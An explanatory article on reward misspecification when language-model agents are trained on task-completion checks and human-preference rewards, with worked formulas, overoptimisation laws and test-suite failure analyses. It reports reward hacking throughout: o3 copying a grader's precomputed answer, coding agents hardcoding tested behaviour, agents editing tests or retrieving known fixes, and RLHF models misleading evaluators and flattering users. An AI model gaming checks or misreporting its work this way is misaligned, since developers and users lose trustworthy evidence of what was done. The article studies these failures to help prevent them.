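# Reward misspecification when long-horizon AI agents are trained on task completion

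## What a task-completion reward is and how it can be wrong

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between what the designers of an AI system want done and the measurable quantity that training maximises. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, a set of training methods that score a program's actions with a number, called the reward, and adjust the program so that high-scoring actions become more frequent. Developers increasingly train language models this way to work as agents, which run commands, edit files and search the web for dozens or hundreds of steps on a single task. An automatic check often gives a single reward for all that work at the very end. This task-completion reward takes few resources to compute, is consistent, and has made agents better at long tasks, but it can be high even when the agent has not done the task.

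### A bug, three hundred steps and one number

A coding agent might be given a bug report and a copy of a software project's code, and have to fix the bug. It reads files, makes an edit, runs the program, undoes the edit, tries somewhere else, and stops after about three hundred steps. A test suite then runs on the code as the agent left it. Each test is a small program that checks one behaviour of the code. The reward is 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise.

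Working systems look much like this. In *MCP-Universe RL*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an open model on real bug reports. Its only tool was a command line, and a hidden test suite ran in the same container the model had just edited. The model made eight attempts at each bug, and its success rate rose from about 0.11 to about 0.43 over 60 rounds of training. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward for passing every test as the standard recipe for software agents. Its test suites mix fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the buggy code and should pass after the repair, with pass-to-pass tests, which passed before the repair and check that the agent hasn't broken something else. Three hundred steps is long but realistic. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on command-line tasks that could make more than 300 tool calls in one attempt.

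A few terms describe all such set-ups. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, here a language model whose internal weights training adjusts. A trajectory, or rollout, is one complete attempt, with every action the agent took and every observation that came back. The horizon is the number of steps between the start of the task and its reward, so about three hundred for the bug-fixing agent. The checker is whatever issues the reward; many papers call it a verifier. In the notation of Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Explorer-Zero*, training looks for the weights θ that maximise

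J(θ) = E[ R(x, τ) ]

where x is a task from the training set, τ is a trajectory that the policy produces on that task, R is the reward, and E is the average over tasks and trajectories. For the bug-fixing agent with m tests, R is a product:

R = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ

Each c is 1 if its test passes and 0 if it fails, so a single failure makes the product 0. If the agent attempts a bug eight times and three attempts pass every test, the estimate of J for that bug is 3/8, and training adjusts θ to increase this estimate. The formula includes only test results, so a readable repair and an unreadable one receive the same reward unless some test distinguishes them.

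Some developers give partial credit instead of an all-or-nothing reward. Yang and colleagues found that the model they first trained with a binary reward never outperformed the one they had started from, and they switched to counting how many of the checker's assertions passed. This gives training a more detailed signal, but training still maximises only the checker's output.

### Proxy reward and intended objective

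R differs from the intended objective, U, which is the score that a fully informed designer would give a trajectory, taking into account the constraints that nobody wrote into the tests. No one can compute U for the many thousands of trajectories used in training, so R serves as a proxy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines misspecification as any failure of the proxy to preserve the true objective's ranking of behaviours. By this definition, R is misspecified if it scores a worse trajectory above a better one, but not if it merely uses a different scale from U.

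Suppose the bug-fixing agent can end up in one of three places, with invented values for U:

| What the agent leaves behind | U | R |
|---|---|---|
| A real repair; all tests pass | 1 | 1 |
| An honest partial repair; one test still fails | 0.5 | 0 |
| Code that returns the right answer only for the input quoted in the bug report, which is also the input the tests use | 0 | 1 |

One policy produces a real repair in 40% of attempts and an honest partial repair in the rest. Its average R is 0.4 and its average U is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. A second policy produces a real repair in 30% of attempts, the special-case code in 50% and a partial repair in 20%. Its average R is 0.8 and its average U is 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.4. Training on R favours the second policy, even though it fixes fewer bugs. Special-casing the quoted input is an exploit, meaning a strategy that wins the reward without doing the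 task as intended. The general term for such behaviour is specification gaming, though many sources call it reward hacking.

### What "objective" means when a program gives the reward

The reward for a language model usually comes from one of two sources. The older method asks people which of two outputs they prefer and trains a second network, the reward model, to predict their answers. The reward model's score is called a learned preference reward. The newer method runs a checker at the end of the attempt. *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open language models, introduced this method as "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". It keeps the training procedure but replaces the reward model with a verification function. Typical checks include unit tests, exact-match answers in mathematics and proof checkers. The two methods can overlap, because a checker can itself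 be a model. For their web-research tasks, Luo and colleagues used a language model to compare the agent's answer with a reference answer.

Writers often describe verifiable rewards as objective, and they are in the sense that a machine computes the verdict, with no human judgement at that moment, and gets the same result every time. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, presents them as a way to eliminate the subjectivity of human preferences by substituting deterministic signals that a program can check. A test program also cannot be flattered, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) puts it, whereas a learned scorer is an approximation with flaws that the policy can exploit. These advantages matter in practice, but they don't ensure that the verdict captures the task. People chose the tests, and a behaviour that nobody wrote a test for has no effect on the reward.

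*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues that training without a reward model eliminates reward-model error, so the only remaining failure is a solution that passes verification without being correct. That is a broad category of failure. Wang and colleagues instead emphasize that verifiable signals are narrow and that whatever they don't measure can deteriorate.

A coding agent can pass a sound set of tests without finishing its task, as an experiment at Microsoft shows. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two commercial coding agents to rebuild a data table as a library of reusable components, and scored the results with 222 tests of the table's behaviour. A correct library would pass all of them. The tests ran against a demonstration page, because a component has no behaviour until a page uses it. In the six runs where the agents had no access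 to the tests, they delivered real but unfinished libraries that passed between 148 and 189 tests. In the other twelve runs, the agents could call the tests while they worked, and all but one run scored 221 or 222. But in seven of those twelve, the agent had written some of the tested behaviour directly into the demonstration page, and the library's own version was unused or missing. One run passed all 222 tests although its library had no working code for resizing, and another passed 221 without containing a library at all.

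This was a small study of two agents on one task. It involved no training, so the test score was never used as a reward. If the all-tests-pass rule were applied to its results, every unfinished but usable library would earn 0, and the page with the hollow library would earn 1.

A checker can also withhold reward from good work. Yang and colleagues used a language model to audit their training tasks, giving most weight to whether the instructions matched what the checker enforced. Where they did not match, the agent would lose reward over a requirement it had never seen. The audit also looked for other defects, and one pass accepted only 5,902 of 15,000 tasks outright.

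### The boat race

The classic case of misspecification predates language-model agents. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people think the goal is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. Clark and Amodei used the score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect the informal goal. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats, went the wrong way and never finished the race, but it scored on average 20% more than human players.

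The learning algorithm worked as intended here. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses this case, among others, to argue that the fault in such behaviour is in the task specification, not in the learning algorithm. It adds that a better algorithm can make matters worse, because when the specification is slightly wrong, a strong learner may find an intricate loophole that a weak one would miss.

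A task-completion reward would have stopped the boat from circling in the lagoon, because a reward of 1 for crossing the finish line and 0 otherwise gives nothing for circling. But the definition of completion can still be wrong. Krakovna and colleagues also describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over. "The bottom face is high" was a reasonable description of a finished stack, just as "the tests pass" is a reasonable description of a fixed bug, but each leaves out something its author took for granted.

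The CoastRunners agent had no general knowledge of boats or races, so it had no way of telling that its behaviour was unintended, whereas today's agents sometimes can. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 was asked to write fast graphics-processor code. o3 wrote a program that searched the computer's memory for the answer the grader had already calculated, and returned that. When METR then asked whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, however, it reliably answered that its exploits were in line with what the user wanted.

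This rules out the explanation that agents game their tasks because they cannot tell what people mean. A model's ability to describe U does not make training favour U, because only R enters the objective. The knowledge of software that lets a model describe the intended repair also helps it see how a test suite works and where its coverage is thin.

### Three failures that look alike

A trained agent may do something its designers did not want because the reward is wrong, but two other problems can cause this even when every reward is correct. The literature does not always distinguish the three. Wang and colleagues, for example, list goal misgeneralisation among the synonyms and closely related terms for reward hacking, although "goal misgeneralisation" was coined for cases where the reward is correct.

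In the failure described so far, the reward is wrong. The bug-fixing agent special-cases the quoted input, so the suite passes and R is 1, but the bug remains for every other input. Developers can find this failure by reading high-scoring trajectories and asking whether the designers would accept them.

Training can reinforce the wrong steps even when the test result is correct for the attempt as a whole, so a perfect test suite would not solve this problem. Suppose that in a 300-step attempt, the agent deletes a configuration file at step 40 for no reason, restores it at step 90, and finds the real bug at step 210. The tests correctly pass, but a single final reward does not show which steps led to it. The simplest training methods credit every step equally, so the pointless deletion becomes slightly more likely along with the repair. Those methods also penalize the good steps in a failed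 attempt. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a single wrong tool call at turn 3, for which dozens of correct later actions receive the same penalty. The problem grows with the length of the attempt, and the paper cites one software-engineering set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (word fragments) per attempt.

In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is right throughout training, but the agent still learns to pursue something else. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with specification gaming. The system's behaviour fits the intended goal during training, but in a new situation it competently pursues a different one. As *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out, optimising for a reward R does not guarantee a model that pursues R. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic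 Risks* (2025) describes a game-playing agent that was rewarded only for collecting a coin. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end of the level. Suppose the bug-fixing agent had a sound test suite for every training task, so that fixing the bug and satisfying the tests always coincided. An agent that learned "satisfy the tests" would earn the same rewards as one that learned "fix the bug", so the training record would not distinguish them. The difference would appear only in a changed situation, such as a project with a mistaken test, where the agent may break correct code to make that test pass.

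The failures can also occur together, and it is often impossible to tell from behaviour alone which of them caused it. METR notes that o3 received no reward for its scores in METR's evaluations, so its cheating there is evidence of something it had learned earlier, presumably in training environments that rewarded exploits. If so, a wrong reward taught o3 a habit that persisted where there was no reward. The agents in Microsoft's experiment may have carried over a similar habit, or they may have learned from perfectly accurate tests that passing is what matters. Ma and colleagues leave open whether training after the initial language-modelling stage shaped the agents' behaviour.

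## What goes wrong with rewards learned from human preferences

Before automated checkers became common, developers trained language models mostly on people's judgements of their replies. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), made raw text predictors far better at following instructions. It also fails in ways that researchers have measured in some detail. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, cited one of these failures as its reason for using rule-based checks instead.

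### From comparisons to a score

A learned preference reward starts from comparisons. For OpenAI's InstructGPT models, the subject of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt. A ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. The reward model learns to give every reply a score that predicts these results through the Bradley–Terry formula:

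P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

Here a and b are the scores of replies A and B. The model predicts an even split when the scores are equal, that people choose A 73% of the time when A leads by 1, and 95% of the time when A leads by 3. Training minimises −log P for the choice the contractor made. If the model predicted A at 73%, this loss is 0.31 when the contractor chose A and 1.31 when they chose B. In the second case, training raises B's score relative to A's. The predictions depend only on the gap between the scores, so adding 10 to both has no effect.

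*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the formula assumes each reply has a hidden strength, which people's choices reflect with some noise. In practice, the choices are very noisy. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and the reward models correctly predicted about 70% of the choices made by contractors whose data was not used in training. When people want different things from a reply, a single score can only average their preferences.

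In the second stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − λ KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r is the reward model's score for reply y to prompt x, π is the policy in training, π₀ is the model it started from, and λ sets the weight of a penalty for drifting away from π₀. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures that drift. It is the average, over the new policy's replies, of the logarithm of how much likelier each reply has become. A policy that always gives a reply which π₀ gave one time in a hundred has a divergence of log 100, or about 4.6. The InstructGPT team added the penalty to limit over-exploitation of the reward model. In their set-up each attempt consisted of one prompt, one reply and one score, so the horizon was a single reply.

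Even with the penalty, a slight preference among raters can become a strong one in the policy. The policy that maximises the expression above multiplies each reply's starting probability by exp(r/λ), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose two replies start out equally likely, and people prefer the more flattering one 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, their rewards then differ by only 0.2. With λ = 0.05, the largest penalty that *Tulu 3* tried when training against a reward model, the odds become exp(0.2/0.05), or about 55 to 1, and the policy gives the flattering reply 98% of the time. Training normally stops well before this optimum, but it moves towards it.

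### The overoptimisation law

Training hard enough on an imperfect score eventually lowers the quality that the score was supposed to track. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, called this overoptimisation and measured it on models of the GPT-3 generation. Human labels would have cost too much, so they had a large reward model play the part of the human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, smaller proxy reward models learned from the labels, and a policy trained against a proxy. Gao and colleagues could then read off the gold score at every stage. The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and later fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score fitted

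G(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and G is the gain over that model. The constant α describes how much each unit of distance brings at first, and β how quickly that return erodes. To find the peak, set the derivative to zero:

G′(d) = α − β log d − β = 0, so log d = α/β − 1, and d = exp(α/β − 1)

With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d = exp(1), or about 2.72:

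| d | KL divergence | True gain G |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.98 |
| 7.39 | 54.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | −1.51 |

The model's true performance peaks at some point in training, and training past that point makes the model worse even as its proxy score improves. The peak's location depends only on the ratio of α to β. Whatever the constants, the whole gain is gone once the KL divergence reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models had a lower β and about the same α. In the example, lowering β to 0.4 moves the peak out to d = 4.5 and raises its height to 1.79. A developer who has only the proxy score sees it rise throughout and cannot tell where the peak was.

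Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall in true quality to the policy moving towards replies unlike those in the comparisons. For example, if longer answers were always better among the replies that people compared, the reward model learns that longer is better at any length. They had seen optimised policies write very long answers where a short one would have been preferable. Random error in the reward model does not explain the fall, because if the proxy were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise of the same variance, half of every gain in the proxy score would be real and true quality would never go down.

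In these experiments, the drift penalty helped no more than stopping training early, because the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. They also note that the gold model was not a person, so mistakes by human raters come on top of the measured effect. The policies were too weak to manipulate the scorer deliberately, so the experiments could not capture that behavior either.

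*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the same formula fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and that correcting for length did not eliminate overoptimisation. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) showed that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of preference comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

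### Length, flattery and confident errors

When policies exploit a learned preference reward, they usually do it by producing features that accompanied good answers in the comparison data, such as length, an authoritative tone and tidy formatting. Wang and colleagues argue that policies drift towards these features because producing them is easier than reasoning better.

The most studied problem is flattery, known as sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five AI assistants they examined. In existing preference data, people were more likely to favour a reply that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

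How strongly raters favour replies that agree with the user depends heavily on whom developers ask and how. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) graded replies from three preference datasets by how far they agreed with the user. It subtracted the share of pairs in which the preferred reply was less agreeable from the share in which it was more agreeable. The margins were 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and in all three datasets the two replies were most often equally agreeable. Much of this preference also appeared where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. But on moral or interpersonal claims that were wrong, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two models' replies, and −2.3 points in a dataset designed to sample diverse values. Even small margins can cause harm, because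 optimisation can greatly amplify them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that earlier studies had often left unclear whether the learned reward, the training algorithm or their interaction causes the increase in sycophancy.

Confident wrong answers are more serious, because they undermine the raters themselves. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small language models with ordinary methods and paid people to judge the results. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to check each answer about a long passage, and ten students had ten minutes for each program. Training made people accept more of the output, by between 6 and 14 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. The table gives the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as right:

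| Task and training reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions; reward model fitted to judgements on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions; reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming; two simple unit tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models invented authoritative-sounding statistics and argued for wrong answers more consistently than before. When checking programs, evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's output and wrote slightly more tests for it, so they were not putting in less effort. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, correctness improved and the models misled people far less often, so the problem was the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

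The programming result from Wen and colleagues is only partly about rewards learned from human preferences. They had too few human judgements to fit a reward model for code, so they used the two easiest tests as a stand-in for a hurried reviewer. Because this checker was weak, the policy learned to write tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own tests but were still wrong.

### Two cases at OpenAI

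On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this behaviour to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that, together, these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

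OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update based on the positive results. User approval was both part of the reward and one of the measures of success, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on both.

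A small error in a reward can spread widely. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins in them. An audit of the reward meant to encourage this personality found that, in 76.2% of the datasets, it scored outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above outputs to the same problem without them. OpenAI does not specify whether the reward was based on people's comparisons or a grading model, but it scored style and had the same flaw of favouring a surface feature.

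Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI's explanation involves a loop in which model outputs containing the tic went into the examples for later training, making the tic more common still. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause. A habit of overstating how well a task went could spread in the same way, and it would be much harder to detect than mentions of goblins, which do little harm and can be counted with a word search.

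### Why laboratories turned to checkable outcomes

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that, for mathematics, code and logic, DeepSeek rewarded only correct answers and a required format. It avoided neural reward models for these tasks because it had observed that policies exploit such models during large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them takes substantial computing power and complicates the process.

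DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model for 10,400 steps on rule-based rewards, and its average accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics test, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. For the final R1 model, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second reinforcement-learning stage, because using them for longer risked reward hacking. In one run with a reward model for helpfulness, the reward rose while performance on programming-contest problems fell. DeepSeek had built that reward model from another model's judgements and had matched the lengths of preferred and rejected replies to remove the well-known length bias. The result was observed during development, not in a controlled comparison of the two kinds of reward, but it matches the pattern that Gao and colleagues had measured.

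*Tulu 3* applied verifiable rewards after preference training, using about 30,000 prompts in mathematics and precise instruction-following to improve those skills. Adding a reward model's score to the verifiable reward gave worse results on school mathematics problems and noisier results overall than using the verifiable reward alone. But overoptimisation still occurred. As the policy moved further from its starting point, its average score across a broad set of tests usually fell.

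### What preference rewards supplied

A person comparing two replies can object to something that nobody thought to list. The InstructGPT contractors had instructions to consider truthfulness and harm even when the prompt mentioned neither. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model's output in 85% of comparisons with the original GPT-3's, and the trained models made up facts less often. A learned preference reward puts some penalty, however imperfect, on conduct that a human reader would dislike, whatever the outcome. A checker that runs tests on the final code has no such penalty, so the bug-fixing agent loses no reward for pointlessly deleting the file and then restoring it.

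Without that penalty, R1-Zero produced reasoning that was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, since neither fault affected whether the answer was right. DeepSeek later added a reward for keeping to one language, even though this slightly reduced performance. Preference rewards also offer limited protection, because people can penalise only what they notice. DeepSeek's helpfulness score covered only the final summary of each response, although its safety score covered the reasoning as well.

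Current training therefore tends to combine both kinds of reward. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the response among its signals, and says their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. R1's training divided the two kinds largely by subject, with rules for mathematics, code and logic and reward models for general requests. Under that division, the tasks scored by rules carry no penalty for conduct people dislike.

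Adding the two rewards together on the same task creates a different problem. Suppose the total is the checker's 0 or 1 plus w times a preference score between −1 and 1. An exploit that passes the tests but gets a preference score of −1 earns 1 − w, and an honest partial repair that fails the tests but gets a preference score of 1 earns w. The honest repair earns more only if w is above 0.5. But then a failed repair with a charming report can also earn more than a real repair with an irritating one.

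## How a completion check comes apart from the task

A test suite can pass a wrong repair (a false positive) or fail a correct one (a false negative). *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study by Alibaba's Qwen team, notes that both errors corrupt training by reinforcing bad repairs or penalising good ones. The damage depends heavily on whether the agent can change how often the errors occur.

### Four faults in the bug-fixing agent's tests

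The tests may cover too little, which is how the special-case code in the earlier example passes. Sometimes they don't test for the bug at all. One real task in *The Verification Horizon* requires a physics package to load even when an optional library is missing, but its tests check unrelated plasma calculations. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with 731 public tasks from the history of real software projects. Software engineers judged insufficient test coverage to be the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, while a review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, put the figure at 4.1%.

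A suite can also reject correct work. Developers often take the tests from the pull request (a proposed code change) that originally fixed the bug, and the programmer who made that fix wrote the tests to check one particular solution. If the tests call a helper function by the name the programmer chose, an equally good fix that uses another name earns 0. In one of the Qwen team's examples, the instruction was a few words asking for code to delete a dataset, but the test required an output message containing the original programmer's typo. Another instruction was only "do-while loop", but the tests also required support for unrelated operators.

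OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, because their tests check too little or are too strict, or because their instructions omit or contradict what the tests require. Broken tasks are easy to mistake for hard ones. The tasks that the Qwen team's model never solved were defective much more often than those it usually solved.

A third fault is leaving the answer, or the scoring code, within the agent's reach. The bug-fixing agent might find the programmer's repair on the internet, edit a test, or change a configuration file so that the failing test doesn't run. The Qwen team looked for such behaviour in its Qwen-Turbo model's attempts at training tasks. It had already removed later changes from each project's history and disabled network access for tasks that did not need it. The model passed 60.0% of its attempts overall:

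| What the agent did | Share of attempts | Pass rate in those attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved the actual repair | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Searched outside sources for information about the repair | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Searched the project's history for the repair | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Chose its edits by reasoning about the grader | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Wrote code specialised to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
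| Changed tests or expected outputs | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Altered the test configuration or environment | 8.3% | 41.5% |

Retrieving the repair is the only behaviour with a pass rate far above average. The low rates at the bottom don't prove that tampering was useless, because an agent may resort to it mainly on tasks where it would otherwise have failed. The categories are also broad. Test tampering, for example, includes a case where an agent added a new file to the test folder to reproduce a bug.

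Finally, the agent can receive a reward of 1 even if it causes damage or breaks instructions in ways that no test covers. It might repair the function but also change a setting for the whole project, paste the same block of code into six files, or ignore a request to leave the public interface alone.

Human reviewers often object to work that passes automated tests. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark built from real bug reports. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them, so their judgements were inconsistent. After adjusting for this, METR estimated that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the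 tests. Some objections were about style, but some patches broke unrelated code or did not fix the reported problem. The tests rarely failed valid patches. The maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 bug reports and found a valid patch for only one of the reports.

The patches came from models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, which could not revise their work after a review, so current agents may do better. But these were small repairs, and the human versions changed about 17 lines on average. METR's *Research Update* (2025) had looked at 18 much larger changes and found that agents often wrote working code that the projects could not use without further changes.

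### When the errors are noise and when they are exploits

A short formula separates harmless checker errors from dangerous ones. Let p be the share of attempts that really fix the bug, n the probability that the tests reject a real fix, and f the probability that they accept a wrong one. The agent earns a reward of 1 either by fixing the bug and passing, or by failing to fix it and passing anyway:

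E[R] = p(1 − n) + (1 − p)f = f + p(1 − n − f)

With p = 0.4, n = 0.1 and f = 0.05, the average reward is 0.36 + 0.03 = 0.39.

Suppose first that the agent's behavior doesn't affect n or f. The average reward is then linear in p, with slope 1 − n − f. If n + f equals 1, the reward carries no information about p, and if it is above 1, training would push p down. If n + f is below 1, the agent can increase its average reward only by fixing more bugs, and the errors only make learning slower. With n = f = 0.2, the slope is 0.6, so the difference in average reward between two policies is 60% of the difference in p. If both policies succeed about half the time, detecting that difference takes about 1/0.6², or 2.8, times as many attempts as it would with an error-free check.

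But f is an average over the wrong attempts that a particular policy makes. If more of those attempts are of a kind that passes, f goes up even though nobody has changed the tests. The table keeps n at 0.1 and compares two directions that training could take:

| Policy | p | f | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| After learning to fix more bugs | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.56 |
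| After learning to special-case the tests | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

The third policy earns the most and fixes the fewest bugs. For small changes, the formula gives

change in reward ≈ (1 − n − f) × (change in p) + (1 − p) × (change in f)

At the starting point, the two coefficients are 0.85 and 0.6, so f has to rise by 1.4 percentage points to compensate for each point lost from p. On a hard bug with p = 0.05, a rise of 0.9 points is enough. Exploits are therefore worth more on tasks that the agent rarely solves honestly.

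The Qwen team's results show a similar reversal. It compared an unmonitored baseline with a model trained under a monitor, a program that read each attempt and reduced the reward when it found a shortcut such as looking up the original repair. On average over three benchmarks:

| Model | Passed the tests | Passed with a flagged shortcut | Passed without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmonitored | 68.8% | 28.6% | 40.2% |
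| Monitored | 61.1% | 0.6% | 60.5% |

A developer who looked only at test results would have chosen the unmonitored model. But the last column measures p imperfectly. An agent that used a shortcut might have been able to complete the task without it. The same monitor was also used in training and to measure the outcome, so any exploit it missed counts as a clean pass.

### What an ungameable proxy would require

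A developer might hope for a proxy that omits some detail of the task but can never lead training astray. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proved that such proxies hardly exist. They call a proxy R and a true reward U hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_R(π) < J_R(π′) and J_U(π) > J_U(π′)

where J is again a policy's average reward. Moving from π to π′ then improves the proxy score and makes the real result worse. If there is no such pair, the two rewards are unhackable.

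Their main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open region, which roughly means that the set includes some policy and every policy with only slightly different action probabilities. Two rewards are unhackable on such a set only if they rank all its policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same score. The set of all policies contains an open region, as do the set of policies with close to the maximum reward and the set of nearly deterministic policies, so the theorem still applies if we ignore bad or erratic policies. It assumes finitely many situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action.

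The condition is so restrictive because average reward is a weighted sum. It adds up the reward for each action in each situation, multiplied by how often the policy takes that action there. If two such sums put genuinely different weights on behaviours, slightly changing how often the policy chooses each behaviour can raise one sum and lower the other.

Training on R can favour a worse policy even if the tests classify every attempt correctly. Suppose U is 1 for a real repair, 0.5 for an honest partial repair and 0 for no progress, while R is 1 for a real repair and 0 otherwise. R never ranks a worse outcome above a better one, but it gives partial repairs the same score as no progress. One policy makes a real repair in 40% of attempts and no progress in the rest, so its average R and average U are both 0.4. Another makes a real repair in 30% of attempts and a partial repair in the other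 70%, so its average R is 0.3 and its average U is 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.65. Training on R favours the first policy, although the second has the higher average U.

The outlook is better when the list of possible policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues prove that some unhackable proxy with a different ranking then always exists, provided that the policies differ in behaviour. Their example is a robot that either cleans or skips each of three equally important rooms. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is safe, even though it ignores the kitchen. Rewarding only the attic is unsafe because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. In this example, a reward can safely omit rooms only if together they matter no more than any single room it includes. The result is of little help for language models, because they choose each word at random using probabilities that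 training can adjust by tiny amounts.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. A proxy is hackable if some change of policy would raise the score but lower the true reward, even if training never makes that change. The definition also covers cases where excellent but complicated behaviour scores badly, even though training is unlikely to discover that behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more lenient test for proxies that correlate with the true reward under some base policy. Optimising such a proxy counts as reward hacking only if it leads to a lower true reward than the base policy's. In the example with n = 0.1, the policy that special-cases the tests meets this definition because p has dropped from 0.4 to 0.3. A policy that reached p = 0.5 would not meet it, even if it had also learned many exploits.

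### Gradual drift and sudden loopholes

A learned preference reward gives graded scores, so the policy drifts in small steps, and Gao and colleagues could fit the result to a smooth curve. An all-or-nothing checker gives no intermediate scores to guide that drift. If two tests fail, an agent that disables one earns 0, while an agent that disables both earns 1, the same as for a real repair. That full reward is available from the start of training, whether or not the policy has found the loophole.

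The penalty that developers use in preference training to keep a model close to its starting point is also less useful here. Suppose the starting model makes a real repair in 4% of attempts and uses an exploit in 1%. Both earn a reward of 1, so optimising the penalised objective multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. With the earlier λ of 0.05, nearly every attempt passes at the optimum, and one in five passing attempts is still an exploit.

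A developer who finds a loophole can often close it, but can't fix drift towards wordiness or flattery by changing a single line of code. However, a loophole may be hard to notice, because the pass rate rises whether the agent is learning to repair bugs or to disable tests. In the Qwen team's unmonitored run, the share of clean passes fell sharply late in training, while the overall pass rate could stay high.

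Checkers that are language models tend to fail gradually. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts explicit rule-gaming under verifiable rewards with subtler exploits of model graders, such as sycophancy, self-praise and verbosity.

### Bad graders and incomplete rubrics

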